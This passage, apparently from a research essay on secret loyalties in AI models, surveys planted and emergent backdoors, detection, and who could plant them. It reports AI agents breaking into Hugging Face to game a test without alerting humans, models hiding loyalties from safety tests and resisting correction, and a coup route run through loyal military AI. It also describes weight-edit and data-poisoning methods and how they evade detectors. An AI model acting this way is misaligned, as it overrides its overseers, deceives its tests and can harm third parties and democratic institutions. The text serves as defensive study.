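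In the version that sends a user's conversation to an outsider, the model wrote a message that began with the real conversation in 37% of chats between 500 and 700 tokens long and in 75% of longer ones. The researchers compared only the first 30 tokens, so the conversations may not have leaked in full. They also made a more selective backdoor that required both a code word and a minimum length. An investigator who guessed the word but tried it only in short messages would miss this backdoor.

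Fine-tuning on an unrelated task weakened the length trigger without removing it. In the model that revealed system prompts, the backdoor still worked about 40% of the time after this training, and the model performed normally on the new task. If a customer's fine-tuning left each of 10,000 copies with a 40% chance of responding, about 4,000 would still act together.

### Changing a handful of neurons

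Someone who can edit the file that stores a model's weights can plant a backdoor without poisoning any data. In November 2026, Zeng and colleagues at Microsoft published a method called Lazarus, which does this by altering fewer than ten neurons. A neuron here is a small unit of the model, defined by a few rows and columns of weights, that activates on certain inputs and makes certain next words more or less likely. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had discovered the central idea on its own in February.

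Large models contain many dormant neurons, which have almost no effect on ordinary text. Lazarus rewrites a few of them so that they stay inactive until a trigger appears, then make the model output a chosen sequence of tokens, using roughly one neuron per token. If the model is an agent with command-line access, a handful of tokens is enough to do great damage, because a short command can download and run a much longer program. The trigger can be any ordinary string that turns up in the agent's work, such as the date 1 January 2027, which is the paper's opening example.

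In Nemotron-Terminal-8B, a model built for command-line work, the team altered seven of the more than 12,000 neurons in one layer. The payload appeared in at least 98.8% of test cases that contained the trigger and in none that lacked it. The method also worked on two larger models, but less reliably on at least one of them. Qwen3.6-27B produced the payload in at most 84% of triggered cases, and in 51% when the team fitted the edit to only 23 examples.

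A theorem in the paper helps to explain why ordinary tests miss such an edit. It uses KL divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another, which is zero when they are identical. Suppose that switching off the chosen neurons changes the model's next-word probabilities on ordinary inputs by an average KL divergence of κ. Under the theorem's assumptions, there is then an edit that produces the payload and whose average effect on those inputs is at most

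√(κ/2) + ε,

where ε can be as small as one likes. The effect here is the largest gap between the probabilities that the original and edited models give to any set of next words. In two of the three models, κ stayed below 0.001 even with 128 neurons switched off. That puts the first term at about 0.022, or two percentage points. The main assumption is that the model's internal state cleanly separates inputs with the trigger from inputs without it, and the guarantee covers only a specified collection of ordinary inputs. In practice the edited Nemotron model drifted further than this ideal, with a KL divergence of 0.018 when the team used 23 examples and 0.0022 when it used about 2,400.

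A fixed sequence of tokens may also fail in some agent programs, because different programs expect commands in different formats and a command in the wrong format does nothing. When Zeng and colleagues tested one edit in a format they had not prepared it for, it produced exactly the right action 40% of the time. A trigger of this kind would therefore make a company's own agents defect more reliably than agents its customers had built with the same model in different software.

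A second Microsoft study, *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (Tanveer, 2026), tried a different method on 18 models from 14 architecture families. The results suggest that the weakness is widespread but not universal. In Phi-2, changing about 0.0002% of the weights made a trigger produce a short marker word, with almost no change on eight test prompts. The edit disturbed ordinary behaviour far more in the much smaller GPT-2, and some other models never produced the target text under the settings tried. Tanveer also cautions that a model that writes a request to use a tool has not yet used it, since the surrounding software may reject the request.

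### Comparing the weights with the original

Lazarus makes large changes to a model's weights in a few places, while ordinary fine-tuning makes small changes almost everywhere. This difference can reveal the edit. Zeng and colleagues had an AI agent build a detector that examines only the suspect model. It caught 91.4% of edited models and wrongly flagged 9.7% of clean ones. That false alarm rate is too high for routine screening. If ten models in a public library of 10,000 carried the edit, the detector would catch about nine of them and raise about 970 false alarms.

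Tanveer's scanner had a similar weakness. It classed four of five backdoored models as backdoored and the fifth as suspicious, but it also classed all 17 clean models as suspicious.

A defender who has the original weights can subtract them from the suspect model's weights to see what changed. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the Lazarus researchers, said in Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* that reliable detection requires this comparison. Microsoft had not seen any attacker use the backdoor technique. The comparison probably helps much less against poisoned data, because the developer's own training writes the backdoor into the weights and no clean original of the finished model exists.

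### How far is a reflex from a loyalty?

The Lazarus payload is a fixed output triggered by a fixed cue, and none of these experiments required a model to have a goal. Whether the same methods could plant a secret loyalty depends on how much more the training would have to teach the model.

In *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats*, Kwon argues that a secret loyalty demands much more of a model than a reflexive response to a trigger, since the model needs a representation of its principal and must judge, potentially on every input, whether to act. Kwon therefore applies Souly and colleagues' figure of 250 poisoned documents only to reflexes, and expects a loyalty that carries over to new situations to need substantially more. If so, filters would have more chances to catch the poison. Kwon is less sure that each poisoned example would look more suspicious, since *Phantom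 Transfer* shows that at least a sentiment can be planted through examples that look innocent.

A commenter whom Kwon calls Roger strongly disagreed. Roger gave the example of a model instructed to be secretly loyal to the Chinese Communist Party and to treat any unexpected mention of bluebells as a signal from its handler. In Roger's view, the model could follow this instruction without further training, because it already knows what the party is, roughly what it wants and how a covert loyalist would behave. Its pre-training data also includes countless examples of people who hide an agenda, such as advertisers, propagandists and disgruntled employees. An attacker would therefore only have to connect a cue to a pattern the model has already learned, much as Betley and colleagues connected a tag to Hitler, and Roger expected that to take fairly little fine-tuning.

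Kwon partly conceded the point, agreeing that a capable model already knows who the principal is and that the essay had been imprecise in suggesting it must learn this. But Kwon argued that following an instruction in the prompt is different from having a lasting disposition from training data. For example, an attacker might train a model to give unusually frank help to users who say they want to assist the party, but it is uncertain whether that model would sabotage an American drone programme while writing code for it. Kwon also thought that imitating a well-known character on cue falls well short of strategic reasoning on someone's behalf.

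The commenter seems to be right about knowledge, and the Hitler experiment is good evidence that a few innocuous facts can call up a great deal of it. The experiment is weaker evidence about conduct, because a model can answer as Hitler in a single reply without pursuing his aims through a long task or holding back when it suspects a test. Phantom Transfer leaves a similar gap, since a model can name the United Kingdom as its favourite country without acting on behalf of the British government.

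The distinction may also be less sharp than the two positions suggest. Kwon's essay notes, crediting a reader, that a model could first write down a goal as text and then act on it. Writing the goal would be a trained association, while acting on it would be goal-directed. A planted reflex could therefore lead to behaviour that looks like loyalty, at least while the text remained in the model's context.

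Neither side has a figure for how much training data it takes to plant a loyalty. The commenter suggested that the best way to find out is to do the training, and Kwon likewise calls for experiments to measure the minimum.

### What nobody has yet planted

Most of the planted triggers sit close together on the two scales of activation breadth and action breadth.

| Demonstration | What the attacker must control | Trigger | Payload | Activation | Action |
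|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | Pre-training or fine-tuning data | A phrase | Gibberish, German, or help with harmful requests | Very narrow | Narrow |
| Betley and colleagues | Fine-tuning data | A request for special tags | A character | Very narrow | Fairly broad, but only in words |
| Draganov and colleagues, version with a trigger | Fine-tuning data | A subject | A stated preference | Fairly narrow | Narrow |
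| *MetaBackdoor* | Fine-tuning data | Length | Disclosure of private text | Narrow rule, often met | Narrow |
| Zeng and colleagues | Weights | Any chosen string | A fixed command | Very narrow | Very narrow |
| Lamerton and Roger | Fine-tuning | A politician's interests | Encouragement of extreme acts | Fairly narrow | Fairly narrow |

The models that Lamerton and Roger trained to favour one politician come closest to a secret loyalty, but they differ only a little from ordinary backdoors. None of these experiments produced a model that responds to a date or password by pursuing an open-ended mission, choosing its own steps over a long task. The Hitler persona is similar in that a small cue changed the model's behaviour broadly, but the change was only in what the model said.

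None of these teams built a model that is broad on both scales either, which would watch every situation for a chance to help its principal and decide for itself what to do. Forethought reports that Kwon and colleagues' research priorities include test models covering the full range of combinations.

The only partial example of broad activation with narrow action is the version of Phantom Transfer without a trigger, in which the model expresses its preference whenever a question invites it. But that model only states an opinion, while the model in Banerjee's case would have to drop its refusals for any task that would benefit the principal.

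Researchers also have not shown that an outsider who can only publish web pages can plant even a narrow loyalty. They have poisoned pre-training text to plant backdoors that make a model output gibberish, switch languages or, in work by Hu and colleagues, run commands. The only loyalty in the table came from people who controlled the fine-tuning. The models were also modest in size. The largest that Souly and colleagues poisoned from scratch had 13 billion weights, and Lazarus has worked on models of up to 31 billion.

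All of these teams also measured a trigger's success in separate tests on a model, and none presented the cue to a working fleet. A fixed command that produces its payload in 98.8% of separate tests should produce it in nearly every copy that meets the same cue under similar conditions. Such tests are a much less reliable guide to how a fleet would act on a planted loyalty, because each copy would judge for itself whether the moment was right.

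## Which triggers arise without anyone planting them?

Training can leave a model with triggers that nobody intended. In July 2026, about 700 of OpenAI's agents attacked another company together, and OpenAI traced their behaviour to ordinary training. Other cases are milder, and in some it is hard to tell whether anyone intended the behaviour.

### How training ties misbehaviour to a setting

If some of a model's training examples show bad behaviour, the model can fit them by behaving worse in general or only when the input resembles those examples. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) proposes that common methods of repairing a model mostly undo the general change and can leave the specific one in place.

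In their simplest experiment, they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on a set of recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest for harmless dishes without fish. The model never gave a harmful answer when asked how to make a quick buck, but 4.3% of its answers were harmful when the question specified the maritime industry. It also gave safe replies to a user bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its replies to a user bored on a fishing trip were harmful. The harmful behaviour had spread to topics far from cooking, but in these tests it appeared only when the prompt involved fishing or the sea.

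An instruction about formatting can have the same effect. The team trained GPT-4.1 on 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary helpful conversation. At most 2.1% of its answers to standard questions were misaligned, meaning harmful, deceptive or extreme. The figure rose to 31.2% when the system prompt included an instruction to write the answer as a Python string.

Some triggers would be very hard to guess. Developers sometimes use inoculation prompting, which means adding a line to the training prompts that explains the bad behaviour in the data, so that the model does not learn to treat it as normal. Dubiński and colleagues tried this on the Hitler data that Betley's team had used to plant a persona, adding the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". The persona almost disappeared when they tested the models without a system prompt. It appeared in nearly every answer under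 the training instruction, and often under the opposite one, "Never adopt any unexpected characters". Under "When roleplaying, be funny!", some of the models called themselves Hitler in 90% of answers and others never did, although they differed only in the random choices during training. An accidental trigger may therefore change when a company retrains its model on the same data.

These were small fine-tuning experiments, and the researchers chose the bad data themselves. They show how an accidental trigger can form, but not how often commercial training produces one.

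### Safety training that worked only in chat

A November 2025 Anthropic study by MacDiarmid and colleagues found a similar split in more realistic training. It examined reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score through a shortcut that the task's designers did not intend. As Dubiński and colleagues describe the study, models that learned to reward hack also became misaligned in other ways. Anthropic then gave them safety training based on people's ratings, using chat-like prompts. Misalignment fell to zero in chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained in some agentic tests, where a model carries out a task with tools.

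That 70% is a share of the misalignment that existed before the safety training. For example, a model that misbehaved in 20% of agentic tests before the training might still misbehave in up to 14% afterwards.

The cue in this case is a whole kind of work. A fleet of coding agents would meet it all day, so they would misbehave steadily from the start rather than suddenly turn. A sudden change is more likely at a company that tests a model in chat, runs it safely as a chatbot for months and then gives every copy tools.

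Inoculation prompting reduced the misalignment in Anthropic's study by 75 to 90%, and the company said it had begun using the method to train Claude. Anthropic tested the models without the inoculating instruction, so it could have missed a trigger tied to that instruction. However, Dubiński and colleagues found weaker triggers when a model trained on its own answers or on examples that included reasoning, and Anthropic's training included both.

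### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a given software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each in its own isolated environment, but many of them fetched software through the same internal service. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the test's 898 tasks include 198 that no model has ever solved. Agents stuck on such tasks started looking for another way to pass.

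Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, used some 1,300 transcripts to reconstruct what followed. One agent concluded that its task was impossible. It noticed that other agents could read the names of folders it created on the shared service, so it used a folder name to ask for ideas. Within five days, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files this way. According to OpenAI, 93% of the tasks they discussed were among the 198 that no model has solved.

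The agents were trying to pass the test and had quickly worked out how to compute the secret strings that served as proof of success. But they expected a grader to read their transcripts and disqualify them for cheating, so they broke into Hugging Face, mainly to learn how that grader worked. No such grader existed, and submitting the computed strings would have been enough.

Early on 11 July, about 20% of the agents on the board were working on Hugging Face. Then one of them showed that a malicious dataset could extract files from the company's servers, and hundreds of others suddenly switched to attacking the company. Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board in that period joined the attack. About 95% of the attackers were copies of one unreleased research model, and nearly all the others were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

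Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One wrote this in its reasoning but continued, giving the reason "task impossible, peers doing it". Another called the activity malicious and stayed out. A handful considered alerting a human, but none tried to. The influence of the peers' example is less clear. An automated analysis of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time found that 97 were interested in the grader and only 21 wanted to help peers. Yet some agents ran experiments for the group even though doing so would probably make them fail their own tasks.

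OpenAI traces this conduct to training. Agents had been leaving one another notes on the same service since May. Some had earned reward after probing systems they were not supposed to touch, which made later probing more likely. The company also thinks that teaching agents to collaborate through an official tool led them to improvise channels when they lacked one. The resulting trigger combined an impossible task, a very long time to work on it and signs of other agents doing the same.

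The incident is good evidence that many copies can go wrong together without a goal that they hold in every setting. OpenAI later found that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym can fall more than a hundredfold when it runs with ChatGPT's normal software and system prompt. A model with a lasting hostile goal might also behave better in a setting that looks like real use, to avoid discovery. But these agents discussed their cheating openly in their reasoning, and Wijk and colleagues found only rare and weak signs that they tried to deceive people.

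Their investigation did not examine whether the agents would do worse things elsewhere. It also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to read the transcripts. The agents talked to one another, so their behaviour reflected persuasion and division of labour as well as a shared response. In terms of the earlier fleet arithmetic, only a small fraction of the copies encountered the cue, but more than nine in ten of those responded. That rate would probably be lower among agents that had not already gone looking for a way to cheat.

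### Grok 4 and its owner's opinions

OpenAI plainly did not want the Hugging Face attack, whatever else about it is uncertain. When a model's behaviour happens to benefit its developer, it is harder to tell whether the developer wanted it.

In July 2025, Willison asked xAI's new Grok 4 for a one-word answer on whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and Palestine (*Grok*, 2025). The model searched X for Elon Musk's posts on the subject and answered "Israel". When the data scientist Jeremy Howard asked about the conflict, 54 of Grok's 64 citations concerned Musk's views, according to MacRumors' *Grok 4 'Truth-Seeking' AI Consults Musk's Stance on Sensitive Topics* (2025). The behaviour varied between runs. Another user saw Grok look for its own past statements instead and answer "Palestine".

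The trigger seems to have been a request for the model's own opinion on a controversial subject. When Willison asked whom "one" should support, Grok consulted a range of sources and made a table of arguments for each side.

Grok's system prompt did not mention Musk, and it included an instruction to look for sources representing all parties. Willison guessed that Grok knew xAI had built it and that Musk owned xAI, and so treated Musk's opinion as a guide to its own. xAI gave much the same account on 15 July, saying that the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions, then searched for what xAI or Musk had said to align itself with the company. *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (The Decoder, 2025) reports that xAI had already written in the system prompt that this was not "the desired policy for a truth-seeking AI". xAI added an instruction to answer from independent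 analysis and promised a fix to the model itself.

The open searches are evidence for an accident, since someone planting a secret loyalty would presumably not want the model to display it. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* treats a loyalty as more incriminating if there are signs of concealment, and less incriminating if it is to someone prominent in the training data, as Musk is. But an executive who wanted a friendly model might not bother to hide the preference, and users cannot check the training. The Decoder noted that xAI had published no system card, the document in which developers usually describe a model's training and tests.

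Researchers could test Willison's explanation by telling Grok that a different company had built it and asking the same questions. If Grok then looked up that company's owner, that would be good evidence for his explanation. If it still looked up Musk, it would be more likely that training had tied the behaviour to Musk personally, though this could also have happened by accident.

### DeepSeek-R1 and politically sensitive words

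The security company CrowdStrike tested whether politics affects the code that DeepSeek-R1 writes. Its *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes 50 coding tasks, each combined with 121 variations in the system prompt. The added words, such as "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan", were irrelevant to the task. The researchers sent every combination five times, for 30,250 requests in total.

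Without them, R1 wrote vulnerable code in 19% of cases. When the prompt mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet, it did so in 27.2%. The rise is about 8 percentage points, which CrowdStrike describes in relative terms as an increase of almost 50%. R1 gave 250 answers to each variation of the prompt, so 68 answers to the Tibet version were vulnerable, compared with about 48 expected at the baseline rate.

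Uren (2025), in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, suspected CrowdStrike of picking its most striking results, because CrowdStrike gave no comparable figure for Taiwan, Hong Kong or Tibet in general. CrowdStrike tested so many variations that about six would look significant at the usual 5% level even if none had any effect. But it reports that mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, all led to significantly less secure code. False positives would be unlikely to fall on just the topics Beijing considers sensitive. A language model graded the code, with 91% accuracy on a sample checked by a person. Its errors matter only if the political words influenced them.

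CrowdStrike thinks DeepSeek probably didn't train R1 to write insecure code. Chinese law requires AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and training R1 to comply may have taught it to associate certain names with something bad, which could then have made its work worse in general. TechSpot's *DeepSeek AI's code quality depends on who it's for* reports that CrowdStrike also considered deliberate sabotage and poorer training code from some regions as explanations. Regional differences might explain the results for Tibet, but not for Falun Gong, which is a religious movement.

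The flaws look more like carelessness than sabotage. In one example the model wrote invalid PHP code, whereas a saboteur would want a program that runs and hides a usable weakness. The effect is also small. If 10,000 copies each did one task under the Tibet prompt, about 2,720 would write vulnerable code, compared with 1,900 without the prompt.

Earlier CrowdStrike results are harder to interpret. Tom's Hardware's *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests* reported that 42.1% of the code was flawed when the request came on behalf of the Islamic State, compared with a baseline of about 23% reported in The Decoder's *Deepseek outputs weaker code on Falun Gong, Tibet, and Taiwan queries*. China bans that group too, so the result is consistent with sabotage, but it is equally consistent with a general link between disreputable customers and bad work. Testing disreputable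 groups that don't matter to Beijing, such as an American street gang, would help distinguish these explanations. Comparing the model before and after its political training would be even better, but only DeepSeek can readily do that.

R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, often after drafting a full plan in its reasoning. CrowdStrike ran the model without DeepSeek's app or filters, so the refusals came from the weights. They resemble what the law requires, and DeepSeek may well have trained the model to refuse on purpose. The same name could therefore trigger both a response the developer intended and one it didn't.

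### Why behaviour is weak evidence of intent

Harmful examples can get into training data through an attack or through carelessness. Dubiński and colleagues note that ordinary data dilutes these examples in either case, and that cues resembling them may then act as triggers. Two models could therefore behave the same way even if someone attacked only one. Records of who added the examples, and when, would be better evidence of an attack than further conversation with either model.

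Even those records may not rule out excuses. The essay on schemer motivations describes a hypothetical employee who claims to have built a disloyal model for research and says that its transcripts leaked into the training data by mistake. According to the essay, this story probably wouldn't survive scrutiny.

### Cues that nobody chose

Someone who plants a trigger can pick a cue that testers are unlikely to supply. Nobody picks the cue for an emergent trigger, but testing has a similar effect because developers tend to fix the misbehaviour their tests provoke. The triggers left in a released model are therefore mostly ones the tests missed.

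A trigger that no one planted can be common in everyday use even if it never comes up in testing. A developer might never think to ask a model about the sea, for example, while a fishing company would mention it every day. Because no one knows the trigger in advance, no one can withhold it until a chosen moment, and ordinary customers may set it off first.

How soon anyone notices depends on how visible the payload is. Grok displayed its searches, so a few curious users were able to expose the pattern. A programmer in Tibet who received insecure code from R1 would have had no reason to suspect more than an ordinary bug, because the model made such mistakes in 19% of cases anyway. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and it took a comparison of thousands of answers to reveal the difference.

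## Who controls a planted trigger?

Full control of a planted trigger means being able to choose the cue, when it appears, and the payload, and to keep other people from using the trigger. Knowing the cue is not enough. Whoever planted the trigger may have only some of these powers, depending on the kind of cue and how much the model decides for itself.

### Four powers, four kinds of trigger

| Trigger | Who chooses the cue? | Who chooses the moment? | Who chooses the payload? | What keeps others out? |
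|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret password | The planter | Anyone who knows the password and can deliver it | The planter | Secrecy |
| Fixed date | The planter | The planter, once, during training | The planter | Control over the date that copies receive |
| Public event | The planter | Whoever causes or fakes the event | The planter | Very little |
| Loyalty that judges for itself | The model | The model | The model, guided by the principal's interests | The model's ability to recognise its principal |

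A password lets the planter wait for a good moment, but someone still has to get it into the model's input. A planter who can only type it into a chat window will trigger only one copy. In the hypothetical that opens their report, Banerjee and Aarne suggest that Chinese intelligence could use a password as the trigger instead of the stylistic markers of American code. Its insiders at tens to hundreds of Western companies and agencies would slip the password into particular files, so the attackers could choose the victims as well as the moment.

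A trigger date needs no delivery network, but whoever planted it can't postpone or cancel it. If the company has replaced the model by then, the attack fails. Because a copy relies on the date it is given, anyone who can edit the system prompt could set off the trigger early or hold it back indefinitely.

A public event, such as a declaration of war, reaches every copy that reads the news, but the planter usually can't control when it happens. A state planning an invasion is an exception, since it can use its own invasion as the cue. Anyone else might be able to set off the trigger with a convincing fake news report.

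With any of these three cues, the planter can fix the payload during training or leave it open. If the planter leaves it open and the cue activates a loyalty, the model chooses what to do. If the cue instead removes the model's restrictions, as in one of the attacks that Davidson describes for Forethought, the model obeys whatever instructions follow, so the planter can choose the payload at the time of the attack. A password that removes restrictions gives the planter the most control, because the model's judgement plays almost no part.

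### A backdoor with a private key

The backdoor in xz Utils, a set of free data-compression programs found on many Linux systems, gave the attacker all four powers. *Wolves in the Repository* (Przymus and Durieux, 2025) traces the attacker's involvement in the project from October 2021 to March 2024. *On the critical path to implant backdoors* (Lins, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2024) describes how the attacker, under the name Jia Tan, won the trust of an unpaid maintainer and then released a version containing the backdoor in February 2024. The backdoor affected the software that handles remote logins and let anyone with the right private key run any command on an affected server, at any time, without logging in.

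A private key is a secret number with a public counterpart. The public number is enough to check that a message came from the key's holder, but not to forge one. A rival who analyzed a backdoor that used this check would therefore learn how it worked without being able to trigger it. An ordinary password is much weaker protection, since anyone who sees it once can copy it. A planter who can edit a model's weights might do better than a password, and *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* mentions cryptographic backdoors as one possibility.

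The key stopped rivals from using the backdoor but didn't hide it. A Microsoft developer noticed that logins were using an unusual amount of processor time, investigated, and exposed the attack about five weeks after the release.

### What the planter leaves to the model

The xz backdoor had no judgement of its own, but Kwon argues in *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* that a secretly loyal model needs a good deal of judgement, because its planter specifies only a goal. The model can then respond to opportunities that nobody foresaw, but the planter loses direct control over when and how it acts. For example, a planter who wants nothing to happen before an election has to hope that the model also decides to wait.

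Even with a narrow loyalty, the planter doesn't fully control when the model acts. The models that Lamerton and Roger trained to favour a politician act when a user shows extreme views that, if acted on, would benefit the politician. Neither the planter nor the politician has to contact the model, and the timing depends on which users talk to it and what they say.

Control over the action is also uncertain, because "advance X's interests" is a vague instruction. The essay on schemer motivations asks whether a loyal model should obey its principal's orders or pursue what the principal values, whose beliefs it should rely on when the two disagree, and what it should do if the principal changes. Suppose a chief executive has second thoughts and tells a loyal model to stop. A model that obeys orders would stop, but one that pursues the executive's long-term interests might decide that the executive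 was mistaken and continue.

### Recognising the principal

A planter can recover some control by training the model to take orders from the principal, but the model then has to know who is giving them. Even a model that takes no orders needs to keep up with its principal's interests, which may change. The essay on schemer motivations concludes that a loyal model probably needs continuing contact with its principal and some way to tell the principal's messages from everyone else's. The model might accept a password, ask about something only the principal should know, or recognise the principal's writing style.

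Defenders can exploit this by convincing the model that its principal is speaking and observing whether it becomes unusually obedient. The essay suggests supporting the deception by training the model on invented documents, editing its written reasoning or altering its beliefs more directly. Defenders can also try again after a failure. Redwood Research's *What's worse, spies or schemers?* points out that a company can erase an AI's memory and run many versions of the same sting operation, which it can't do with a human spy.

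Suppose a company suspects that a model is loyal to its head of research. Testers could write to the model in that person's style, mention a private meeting and ask for something the model normally refuses. They could then send the same request in the names of a dozen colleagues. If the model complied only when the request seemed to come from the head of research, that would be strong evidence of special treatment, but it wouldn't show who planted the loyalty.

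A competent planter would expect the cruder versions of this test and train the model not to respond to them. But a model trained to require strong evidence of identity may also fail to respond to its real principal, or may output odd questions that alert whoever reads the logs. If the planter lets it accept weak evidence instead, it will follow instructions from impostors, including the planter's rivals.

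Impersonation also does little against loyalties that don't depend on contact with the beneficiary. A tester posing as the politician in Lamerton and Roger's experiment would not necessarily set off the hidden behaviour, because it depends on the user's views.

### Who could plant one

Company leaders have the widest access. Banerjee notes that senior executives and technical leads can reach the training infrastructure, use versions of a model that don't refuse requests, and bypass security and monitoring. They will also be among the last people AI replaces at these companies. Banerjee and Aarne add that executives can pass off unusual access as a business need and may influence the reviews meant to catch them.

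More junior staff have less authority but often work more closely with the data and weights, and they attract less attention than an executive who suddenly asks for access. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson suggests that the team responsible for a model's final personality is best placed to tamper with it, because that team could add an unreported last stage of training. If the team could also read the code its colleagues use to test for hidden motives, it could train the model to pass those tests.

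Some insiders might not need to train anything. *Secretly loyal AIs* considers it quite plausible that someone could hide a loyalty clause in innocent-looking text in the system prompt, but considers a plainly worded clause unlikely to succeed. Kwon points to the written principles that some companies use in training. Because these already shape a model's general conduct, someone who altered them might plant a broad loyalty without large amounts of poisoned data.

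States can hack into a company, steal its employees' credentials or recruit the employees themselves. Banerjee expects several states to have covert insiders at the leading AI companies by the time AI automates AI research.

Outside poisoners can only publish or submit data, without knowing whether it will survive filtering or have the effect they want. Banerjee and Aarne call this "spray and pray". Besides publishing web pages, outsiders could coax a chatbot into giving the answers they want and then rate those answers highly, hoping that the company trains on the ratings. Even an outsider who succeeds may not control who can use the result. The text that Pliny the Liberator got into DeepSeek R1's training data let users bypass the model's safeguards, so Pliny apparently wasn't the only one who could use it.

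An AI system could plant a trigger itself if it helps build its successor. Banerjee and Aarne warn that a misaligned model might train its own aims into the next one, and that companies are creating the opportunity by using models for coding and research. Such a model would work close to the training process, but the company can record everything it does there.

Sources disagree about which of these actors is most worrying. Banerjee and Aarne rate states as the most likely to attack, because states have the strongest motives, ample resources and a record of similar operations. They rate insiders and terrorist groups as moderately likely to try, and think terrorists have less chance of success than states. Forethought considers company leaders the greatest danger. The assessments differ partly because Banerjee and Aarne cover any tampering that harms national security, including sabotage,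 while Forethought focuses on someone seizing power over a country.

The number of employees who could plant a loyalty depends on how hard the training is. Banerjee thinks the training would probably be too difficult for one researcher without considerable help from AI, and expects attackers to have an automated researcher do it. If the commenter on Kwon's essay is right that a capable model needs only a little fine-tuning, many more people could do it.

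### From one executive to an army

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published that April, describes how a company leader could use secret loyalties to take over a country. It assumes AI that surpasses top human experts in areas such as weapons development and strategy, and armed forces that have replaced many of their soldiers with autonomous systems. The route has five steps:

1. An AI company replaces its senior engineers with AI systems that follow any legal instruction. Some engineers want ethical limits as well, but managers argue that these would reduce productivity.
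2. The chief executive tells the AI systems to make the next generation secretly loyal to the chief executive. They comply because the instruction is unethical but not illegal, and no human employee finds out.
3. Each loyal generation builds the same loyalty into its successor and works to get it through safety tests.
4. The armed forces adopt systems that the loyal AI has helped to design. They test these carefully, but the company's technology may be so far ahead that nobody outside it can find the loyalty.
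5. The chief executive gives the order, and the military systems seize power.

In this route the models use their own judgement to hide the loyalty and pass it on, but a human decides when to strike. In one of the report's examples, the head of a US government AI project has robots surround the White House after the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict. A date fixed years earlier during training would not have worked, because the timing depended on what the president did.

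The plotter doesn't need to control every AI system. Forethought notes that a few battalions have been enough for past coups when they could keep other forces from intervening. Davidson, who co-wrote its report, told AXRP that 10% of military AI systems could be enough if the other 90% did nothing during a constitutional crisis.

The reason is that soldiers mostly want to end up on the winning side, an argument Davidson takes from Naunihal Singh's *Seizing Power*. Plotters therefore try to convince everyone that the coup has already succeeded. A fleet could help them do this even if it controlled no weapons. Forethought warns that if officers come to rely on a single AI adviser, whoever controls it could have every copy advise them at the same time to support the coup.

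### What a human ally adds

A misaligned model that wanted power for itself could not count on this kind of help. The essay on schemer motivations compares a loyal model with one that only wants to make paperclips. Nobody shares the paperclip model's goal, so it has to deceive people or offer them something in exchange for their help. A loyal model already has an ally with money, legal authority, social standing and access to other people and AI systems. It can leave the military contract to the chief executive, who is entitled to sign it. It also has allies in any other models to which the planter gave the same loyalty.

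Human plotters can also prepare where nobody is watching. Redwood Research points out that a company's employees can plan outside work, meet foreign handlers, set up computers elsewhere and tamper with hardware. A company can restrict what its models see and whom they talk to much more tightly than it can for employees.

Help of this kind doesn't guarantee success. The loyalty has to stay hidden for years, and Davidson notes that someone could invent a better test five years later and run it on stored weights. A general-purpose model also wouldn't control drones and robots directly, so it would have to make hundreds of specialised systems controllable while contractors and military reviewers looked for flaws. A head of state could instead demand obedient military AI openly, which Davidson sees as an advantage over the corporate route because there is no secret to protect.

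Some of the conditions are already in place. According to *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, frontier models serve millions of military personnel on classified networks, support targeting and increasingly automate the development of their successors. A secretly loyal model in those roles could influence advice and decisions, but it would not command the autonomous force that the last step requires.

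### How planters lose control

A trigger can go off by accident, and this is much more likely in a fleet than in a single copy. Suppose 10,000 copies each read 1,000 documents a day, and the cue appears by chance in one document in a billion. On average, a copy somewhere in the fleet will read the cue about once every 100 days. Banerjee and Aarne suggest that an attacker could require two cues at once, such as signs of American code and the name of a particular company. If the second cue appears independently in one document in 100, the average wait rises to about 27 years. But the attacker then has to make sure both cues are present on the day of the attack.

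A password can leak because each use leaves a copy in a prompt, file or log. If copies of a model pass the password to one another, they leave many such records. The payload determines what a thief gains. If the password removes all restrictions, the thief can give the model any orders. If it releases a fixed command, the thief can only choose when to release it. If it activates a loyalty, the model works for the original principal, which may leave the thief worse off than without the password.

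A rival might also take the principal's place. Anyone who can imitate the principal well enough, whether a rival or a defender, could give the model orders. According to the essay on schemer motivations, the principal may also be an organisation or an office, such as the US presidency, instead of a person. The model's loyalty could then pass to whoever takes over the organisation or wins the next election, including the planter's opponents.

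Training may also produce a different motive from the one the planter intended. In Banerjee's example, someone tries to make Claude subtly favour Kim Jong Un in conversations about Korea or sanctions, but ends up with a model that supports authoritarian governments in general, which users would soon notice. Banerjee finds little evidence that this problem will stop attackers, since Phantom Transfer and the loyalties that Lamerton and Roger planted mostly behaved as intended. However, neither experiment planted an open-ended mission.

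Later training can erase a planted loyalty. If a planter inserts one in the ninth month of a year-long training run, it has to survive the remaining three months. Banerjee argues that the planter would therefore need to make the model resist changes to its values. That model might also resist the planter's own corrections, so the planter could be unable to fix a mistake.

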